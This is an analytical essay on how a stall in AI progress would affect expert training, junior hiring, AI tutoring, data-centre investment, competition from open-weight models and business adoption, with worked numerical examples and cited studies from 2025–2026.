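In their model, an apprenticeship is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI when the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72. Below that, further advances in AI could make apprenticeships collapse. If AI alone produces $100,000 worth of work a year and an expert with AI produces $300,000, the ratio is 3. If a better AI model raises both figures by $50,000, the ratio falls to 2.3. By this measure, a stall would make training safer, because the value of AI's work alone would rise more slowly while experts could still learn to get more out of it.

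### The argument of "Borrowed expertise"

Brookings' July 2026 essay *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's productivity gains from AI depend on people who became experts before it existed. Those experts know what to ask and where a confident answer is likely to be wrong, because they spent years solving problems unaided and being corrected. An analyst who writes a memo with AI and one who writes it alone may hand in equally good memos, but only the second has had the practice. The employer sees the memo but not the practice, so the analyst who worked alone looks less productive for having taken longer.

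The essay, by a university professor, predicts that firms will hire fewer juniors and that those they do hire will learn less. In twenty years, it says, the people who should be senior experts will handle familiar tasks well but struggle with new or ambiguous ones. It also predicts fewer fundamental new ideas, because such ideas tend to come from people who know a field deeply enough to see that people in it are asking the wrong question.

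The Boston Consulting Group experiment is weaker evidence than the essay suggests. The essay attributes the consultants' mistakes with GPT-4 to a lack of expertise, but most of the consultants who worked without AI solved the same problem. Many of those who failed with GPT-4 therefore probably had the necessary skill but trusted its answer instead. More years of practice without AI might not have prevented their mistakes.

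The argument also depends on a stall, though the essay doesn't present it that way. If models acquire judgment over the next twenty years, clients will need fewer human experts, and a smaller, less practised generation may be enough. If models stay weak at judgment, the shortage will arrive as today's experts retire. Models might also gain judgment only in fields where results come back quickly. A profession has to decide how many people to train long before it knows which of these will happen.

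### How slowly a shortage appears

Imagine a profession with 30,000 experts, each of whom works for 30 years after qualifying. Training takes ten years, and each year 1,000 people start it, 1,000 qualify and 1,000 retire. Now suppose that firms cut their intake of trainees by 16%, the fall in young workers' employment that Brookings cites, to 840 a year. The table shows the number of experts in three cases: the cut is permanent, hiring returns to 1,000 after ten years, or firms follow the ten-year cut with a decade of hiring 1,160 a year to make up the shortfall.

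| Years after the cut | Cut is permanent | Hiring recovers after 10 years | Firms catch up, then hire 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 28,400 | 28,400 | 28,400 |
| 30 | 26,800 | 28,400 | 30,000 |
| 40 | 25,200 | 28,400 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 25,200 | 30,000 | 31,600 |

After firms cut junior hiring, nothing seems wrong for the first ten years, because everyone who qualifies in that time started training before the cut. If firms react only after those ten years, the number of experts still falls for another decade. Returning to normal hiring leaves the gap open until the missing people would have retired. Hiring more juniors than normal closes it sooner but creates a surplus later, because the larger cohorts are still working when the small ones retire.

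Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, find similar swings in a model of firms that hire juniors partly to replace their seniors. When AI makes workers more productive, firms first freeze junior hiring, then run short of seniors and hire heavily. The swings occur even though these firms plan ahead. Juniors who enter during the freeze become a "lost cohort", while those who follow benefit from the shortage.

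In the long run, the ratio of juniors to seniors returns to its old level, unless AI also helps juniors learn faster. The profession above needs 10,000 people in training at any time. If AI halved the training period, 5,000 would still produce 1,000 experts a year. A fall in the number of junior staff therefore does not always mean a future shortage.

Even 25,200 experts might be enough. They could do the work of 30,000 if each did 19% more, a modest gain compared with the time that AI drafts can save. The greater danger may be that those who qualify have had too little practice to catch the drafts' mistakes.

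### What the hiring records show

The best-known evidence on junior hiring comes from payroll records held by ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used these records to follow firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and divided occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

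On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. (Brookings cites 16%, from an earlier version of the study that used a different calculation.) Older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment has held up. Firms hired fewer young people but didn't dismiss more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

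Something other than AI might explain this. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, and some occupations are more sensitive to interest rates than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI again, after adjusting for several differences between them. The margins of error here are for 95% confidence.

| Adjusted for | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
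|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 ± 7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 ± 8 |
| Working from home | 15 ± 9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 ± 10 |
| All three | 8 ± 11 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it and leaves it statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is hard to interpret because graduates may be having trouble finding work for reasons unrelated to AI. But they also do most of the work that AI can do, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured what AI caused. The gap is also wider in the ADP data than in national surveys.

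Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, get closer to the cause by comparing firms. They used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from about 281,000 American firms, and counted as adopters the 10,433 that had advertised by March 2025 for someone to build generative AI into their operations. Junior employment at adopters moved in parallel with that at other firms from 2015 to 2022, then began to fall behind, and was about 9% lower after six quarters. The trend in senior employment didn't change. Slower hiring again accounted for most of the decline. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs.

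Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the effect of monetary policy by checking whether junior employment at firms that had adopted AI reacted differently to unexpected interest-rate changes, and found no sign that it did. But the fall in junior employment began early in 2023, when models could do far less than they can now. They suspect that many firms were reacting to what they expected AI to do soon. If those expectations were too high, the decline may be temporary. A stall could therefore revive junior hiring, once firms stopped expecting the better model they had been waiting for.

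Other studies find little effect from AI or an earlier cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Sweden's central bank started raising rates seven months before the release, which helps to separate the effect of interest rates from that of AI. ProMarket reports that the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements was due to monetary policy, but that AI is changing who gets hired.

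In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to administrative data up to December 2024. The linked data show which workers actually use chatbots. Early-career jobs had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but the firms that had adopted AI weren't driving the decline. This conflicts with the American comparison of firms, though the Danish data end before more capable agents arrived. In *AI is not displacing young job seekers*, economists at NTNU also found no solid evidence of displacement in Norway.

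The most recent American test, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. It found no significant rise in their unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is reassuring about unemployment but less so about training, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now manages a shop counts as employed but isn't getting the experience needed to become a senior analyst.

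It is therefore fairly clear that American firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, but much less clear how much of this is due to AI. A 19% gap in employment also doesn't mean that 19% fewer people will become experts, because the exposed occupations include some, such as customer service, where few juniors were on a path to a profession.

### Whether people learn less with AI

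Experienced doctors may lose skill when they get used to AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced a system to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without the system. In the three months before it arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% of 648 patients.

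The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload could account for some of it. The margin of error puts the fall between about 1.5 and 10.5 percentage points. If the effect is real, Brookings' argument is too optimistic in one respect, because even people who became experts before AI may not keep all their skill.

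Experiments with learners show cause and effect more clearly. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students GPT-4 to use while practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students who had none, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Another group used a version that withheld answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. These students did 127% better in practice and about as well as the students without AI in the exam, so the hints prevented the harm but didn't improve what students could do on their own.

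Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among adults. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50% on average in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

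Both experiments measured learning over hours or weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to develop. They are good evidence that people can learn less from finishing a task with AI than from struggling through it themselves, but they can't show how large the difference would be after a ten-year apprenticeship.

### AI as a tutor

Supporters of AI in education reply that it could give everyone a private teacher. They often cite the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that one-to-one tutoring raised results by two standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the 98th percentile. Later research has found smaller gains. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020), a review of randomised trials by Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, which would move the same student to about the 64th percentile.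 That is still a large benefit, and AI could provide tutoring cheaply.

A well-designed AI tutor can teach well. Kestin, Miller and colleagues tested one on 194 physics students at Harvard in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). The students learned more than twice as much from it as from a good class on the same material, and usually took less time. The designers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to reveal them one step at a time.

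Brookings accepts that such tutors are possible but objects that people rarely use AI this way. Students ask for the solution, and a product that refused to give it would lose them to a competitor. The essay's claim that no commercial model offers productive struggle is too strong, because since July 2025 ChatGPT has had a study mode that asks guiding questions. But students can switch it off, and juniors with a deadline have even more reason to do so.

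If AI progress stalled, AI tutors would be better at teaching the work AI already does than the judgment people would still need. The physics tutor had the right answers, but a model that can't distinguish a promising research proposal from a poor one can't reliably correct a trainee who confuses them. It could still help trainees study old cases, because the outcomes are on file and the tutor wouldn't have to assess the cases itself.

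### Protected practice in law and medicine

A law firm could turn its closed files into exercises. A trainee would review a contract that later led to a dispute, commit to an opinion and then see which clause caused the trouble. Trainees could work through a range of disputes in months that they might otherwise take many years to meet. Roberts and Wilkins think such simulations are promising, and they don't romanticise the old system. Wilkins points out that nobody has ever shown that reading documents in a warehouse at three in the morning is an effective way to learn.

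Rousse and Scapini doubt that simulation would be enough by itself. People pay closer attention when a client's money or freedom is at stake, and airlines make new pilots fly as co-pilots however many hours they have spent in a simulator. They therefore propose protected jobs for novices, with real but limited assignments that a senior colleague reviews. Novices would use AI, but would also study a shared library of its failures and learn to explain why a particular answer was inadequate. An accounting trainee, for example, would do just enough reconciliations by hand to sense when a machine's version looks wrong. Nobody has yet shown that such a programme produces good experts, or how much unaided work is enough.

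Medicine has better evidence for simulation, at least for practical procedures. *Use of Simulation-Based Education to Reduce Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections* (Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues, 2009) describes a hospital where young doctors had to practise inserting a catheter, or tube, into a large vein on a simulator until they passed a test. Infections in the intensive care unit then fell from 3.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 days of catheter use. Diagnosis is harder to simulate than inserting a catheter, which is a well-defined skill that a trainee can immediately see has gone well or badly. Hospitals could have trainees read old scans and record an opinion before they see the AI's, but the value of the exercise would depend on how accurately the records show what was wrong with each patient.

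Practising on real patients without AI raises an ethical problem, because a doctor who switches off the colonoscopy system to stay in practice may miss a growth that it would have caught. Recorded examinations avoid this risk, but they teach doctors to recognise growths better than they teach them to handle the scope. The doctor could also search first and then turn the system on for a second look, which takes longer but gives the patient the benefit of both searches.

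Someone also has to pay for the training. In the United States, doctors need supervised hospital training to get a licence, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, covers part of the cost. Law firms have no comparable support. Silicon Continent points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, and suggests that competing firms could share the expense.

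In the profession of 30,000, suppose each trainee handles 200 cases a year without AI, at an extra cost of $150 a case. That comes to $30,000 a year per trainee, or $300 million for all 10,000 trainees. A levy of $10,000 a year for each expert a firm employs would cover it. Firms that train nobody would pay too, so they could no longer hire other firms' trainees without contributing to their training.

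Garicano warns against designing training around today's models, because people may need ever more skill to supervise better ones. A stall would remove this problem, but nobody will recognise a stall on the day it begins. In the example, the profession loses another 160 future experts for each year it waits to restore the training places it cut.

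## What a stall would do to AI investment and to adoption

A company that orders a data centre today may wait a year or two for it to open and several more years to recover the cost. Its decision therefore depends more on what it expects customers to pay for AI around 2030 than on what they pay now. Better models raise that amount, because customers will pay more for an hour of computing that completes a day of legal research than for an hour that drafts emails.

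Chip orders also depend on how fast demand is growing. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips, needs 50% more computing next year and must replace 10,000 worn-out chips. It buys 60,000. If demand stops growing, it buys only the 10,000 replacements. The chip maker's sales to the company fall by five-sixths, even though customers use AI as much as before.

Developers also buy chips for experiments and training runs, which are worth paying for only if the next model will be better. Early in a stall they might spend even more, hoping a larger run would end it, but investors wouldn't fund that for long.

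### When a data centre pays for itself

Suppose the chips for a new data centre cost $10 billion and last five years, and electricity, staff and repairs cost $1 billion a year. Customers pay $2.5 billion in the first year. The centre can't add chips, so once it is full, its revenue rises only if each hour of computing sells for more. The table shows three possibilities, in billions of dollars.

| | Revenue rises 30% a year | Revenue stays flat | Revenue falls 20% a year |
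|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Year 2 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Year 3 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Year 4 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Year 5 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Total revenue | 22.6 | 12.5 | 8.4 |
| Running costs | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Cost of the chips | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Profit or loss | +7.6 | −2.5 | −6.6 |

With rising revenue, the company recovers its money after about 3.7 years. With flat revenue it would need 6.7 years, but the chips last only five. Nobody could tell from the first year's sales whether revenue would rise or stay flat.

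If investors also want a return of 10% a year, the profit in the first case shrinks to $2.5 billion in today's money, and the loss in the second grows to $4.3 billion. Higher interest rates can therefore stop a project even if investors are as confident in AI as before.

Once the company has bought the chips, it has good reason to keep using them, because even with flat revenue the centre takes in $1.5 billion a year more than it costs to run. A stall would therefore stop new orders long before companies stopped using existing data centres.

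### Spending and revenue in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to invest $720–740 billion over the year and to invest even more in 2027. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so it couldn't stop spending quickly if AI progress stalled.

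About 65% of Google's recent spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. If the same share applied to all four companies, the equipment they buy in 2026 would lose about $79 billion in value every year until it wore out. For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that rate. The comparison is rough, because the four companies also earn money from their own AI products, and some of their spending is unrelated to AI.

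Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter, but that it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives a loss of $13.5 billion, probably because that figure includes costs excluded from the adjusted one. Anthropic lost only $567 million on revenue of almost $17 billion, though it counts more of the sales made through its cloud partners as revenue than OpenAI does.

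OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. At the end of November its annualised revenue (a recent period's sales extended to a full year) was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). At that level, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. But OpenAI also expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. It reportedly holds $130 billion, which would last a little under three years at that rate.

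The developer's revenue leveled off partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received, and customers who disliked it could buy from Anthropic or Google instead. Yet the model predicted text much better than its predecessors, so a developer's revenue can level off while its technology improves.

### Why AI shares fell

The PHLX index of chip makers' shares fell by 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November, a combined loss of 25%. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that the index was still 33% higher than at the start of the year. On 5 November the Nasdaq, an index made up largely of technology shares, fell by 5.5%.

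The sell-off in AI stocks came two days after US voters had rejected nearly every data centre on the ballot. Investors feared that governments would pause construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). They also worried about higher interest rates and doubted that AI spending would earn enough. The Associated Press' *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) adds that critics thought AI shares had become too expensive. Neither account mentions stalled models. That same month, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, so the fall is not evidence of a technical plateau.

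It does show how much share prices depend on expected growth. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who still expected the largest technology companies to invest over $1 trillion in 2027, but now thought growth in this spending would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. Chip shares fell as much as 11% during the day, even though forecasters like Ives still expected record orders. A week earlier, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had fallen almost 13% in a day even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Its profits had missed expectations and its search business had slowed.

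### How rivals would catch up

Leading developers can charge high prices because their models are ahead. Their cheapest competitors are often open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data and estimates a lag of 4.4 months, longer than Kimi's.

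The value of such a lead depends on how fast models are improving. If time horizons double at a steady rate, then:

leader's horizon / follower's horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

The table applies this to a lag of three months.

| Time horizons double every | Leader's horizon compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.78 times as long |
| 12 months | 1.19 times as long |
| 24 months | 1.09 times as long |
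| Never | The same |

A slowdown would therefore shrink the leader's advantage even if rivals stayed the same number of months behind. If closed models stopped improving and open ones kept their pace, Kimi would catch up in about three months and Ergo in about six. Catching up might take longer, because open-model developers learn from the leaders' methods and would have less to copy. If a shortage of money had caused the stall, they would be short of it too.

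Once several models are equally good, customers can choose the cheapest. In September, Mozilla found that the best open model was slightly weaker than the best closed one but cost 60% as much. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a task that costs it $4 to run. If competition halves the price to $5, the developer's profit on each task falls from $6 to $1, and it has to sell six times as many tasks to make the same profit.

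Price cuts can increase revenue if they attract enough new business. OpenAI's strong third quarter came partly from aggressive price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), but the company also had better models to sell. In a stall, it would have to rely on price cuts and on better products built around the same model.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that by August, open models could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic so successful. They say interchangeable models would be disastrous for leading developers' margins. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* concludes that AI could transform the economy and still be a bubble. Developers might create enormous value but be unable to charge enough to cover their investment.

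Some developers could keep their prices higher by offering better security, support or connections to a customer's other software. They could also cut costs. OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $20.9 billion in the third quarter, so with flat revenue it would have to cut them by 52% to break even. Research and training are the obvious places to save, but cutting them would make it harder to find a way out of the stall.

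A commenter on the bubble essay doubts that a crash would stop research altogether. Companies such as Google could keep funding model training from their own revenue and buy failed rivals' unfinished data centres cheaply. The commenter estimates that revenue of $40–80 billion a year would pay for enough computing to keep scaling up until 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic are already in that range, but a price war could push them below it.

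### Railways, fibre and chips

Investors have lost fortunes on useful technology before. During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, companies raised money for far more lines than passengers and freight could support. By 1850, railway shares had fallen by more than half from their peak, but Britain had about 6,000 miles of track, roughly three times as much as in 1843.

Telecoms companies repeated the pattern in the late 1990s, when they laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in 2002 with about $22 billion of assets on its books. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the business for $250 million. New owners who had paid so little could sell capacity cheaply, which helped internet services grow.

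AI data centres could also be sold at low prices. Suppose the centre with flat revenue fails after two years and someone buys it for $2 billion. Over its remaining three years, it would take in $4.5 billion more than it cost to run, so the buyer would make a profit even though the original investors had lost half their money.

But a railway's new owners had decades to find customers. Fibre also lasts for decades, and engineers can make it carry far more data by changing the equipment at each end. AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner. If computing per dollar keeps improving by a factor of 1.5 each year, chips sold in five years will do 7.6 times as much work for the same money. A stall in models wouldn't necessarily slow that improvement. Spare chips would be worth little if nobody found a use for them within a few years.

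Other parts of the investment would last longer. Google expects its data centres to have useful lives of 7 to 40 years, and another company could fill them with new chips. Trained models don't wear out. Copying one costs almost nothing, so an open-weight model would remain available if its developer went bankrupt, though someone would have to keep its knowledge up to date.

### Why adoption would continue

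Businesses often take decades to get the full benefit of a new technology. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but by 1899 motors supplied less than 5% of the power for their machinery. Many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same system of shafts and belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. The economist Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

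Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up around 1995, after companies had spent years reorganising their work. But motors and especially computers kept improving while companies reorganised, so these examples can't show how much companies would have gained from reorganising if the technology had stopped improving.

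Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote in April 2025 that AI could stop at the level of o3 and Gemini 2.5, then among the best models, and still bring a decade of major changes in medicine, law, education and programming. AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) quotes him and notes that most of the optimistic growth forecasts don't assume human-level AI. Some of these forecasts imply US growth of about 3% a year instead of just under 2%. After ten years, an economy growing at 3% would be about 10% larger than one growing at 2%.

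The data so far give Mollick mixed support. Businesses are buying more AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 48%, and the company says it can't meet demand. The benefits are harder to find. In the 2024 Danish study, chatbots saved workers very little time. EDUCAUSE's *An AI Plateau?* (2025) cites an MIT report that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

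Productivity has risen in the United States since 2023, including in service industries that use technology rather than develop it. In *The economic impact of AI*, the physicist Richard Jones considers it plausible that AI explains some of the rise. But Ana Maria Constantin reports that the Stanford panel found no effect in economy-wide data and concluded that AI is "not yet paying its way".

Nobody can test Mollick's claim directly, because models kept improving after he made it. It was a bold claim at the time, since even six months later agents could complete hardly any of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The best agents can now complete about two-fifths of them, so a decade of change is much more plausible if models stop improving now than if they had stopped in April 2025.

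A stall could even speed up some of the reorganisation. Suppose an insurer spends $5 million to redesign its claims department around a model and then saves $3 million a year. If a new model makes the design obsolete after one year, the insurer loses $2 million. If the design lasts five years, it gains $10 million. In a stall, companies that now wait for the next model would have less reason to wait.

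Adoption would still be uneven. Both enthusiasts and critics misjudged the early internet. EDUCAUSE recalls that enthusiasts expected schools, libraries and shops to become obsolete, while critics thought the internet would never rival the local shopping mall. A law firm may change quickly where it can easily check a model's work, and hardly at all where a mistake could ruin a client.

### Jones's three scenarios

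Jones describes three ways AI might affect the economy. He presents them as scenarios rather than predictions and says he is deeply uncertain about what will happen.

| Scenario | Technology | Economy | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI improves itself and speeds up all other research | Whoever gets there first gains enormous power | Many people in Silicon Valley |
| Excel in prose | Models automate routine work with words, as spreadsheets did with arithmetic | Productivity growth recovers and perhaps doubles, after a delay | Most economists and policymakers outside the AI business |
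| Crash and burn | Models remain unreliable, and cheap rivals take away developers' pricing power | Investors lose huge sums, which threatens the financial system | Contrarians |

A stall would rule out the first scenario for as long as it lasted. The other two could happen together, because "Excel in prose" is mainly about users' gains and "Crash and burn" is mainly about investors' losses. Even under "Excel in prose", Jones expects many early companies to go bankrupt. The survivors would be those that built AI into a wider range of business software.

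In the crash Jones describes, the technology itself disappoints. That looks less likely than when he wrote, around mid-2025, since models can now prove famous theorems and complete many freelance projects. His warning about cheap rivals has held up better. More money is also at risk now. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta expect to invest about three times as much in 2026 as the $246 billion he estimated they invested in AI in 2024.

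Jones also warns that inflated share prices make people feel richer than the economy warrants, so they cut their spending when prices fall. How much a fall would slow adoption depends partly on who bears the losses. Google's shareholders could lose a great deal without making it harder for a hospital or an insurer to borrow. But smaller data-centre companies such as CoreWeave have borrowed heavily, and in November the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. If such companies failed and their lenders had to lend less, other businesses might struggle to borrow what they needed to reorganise around AI, even as AI got cheaper.
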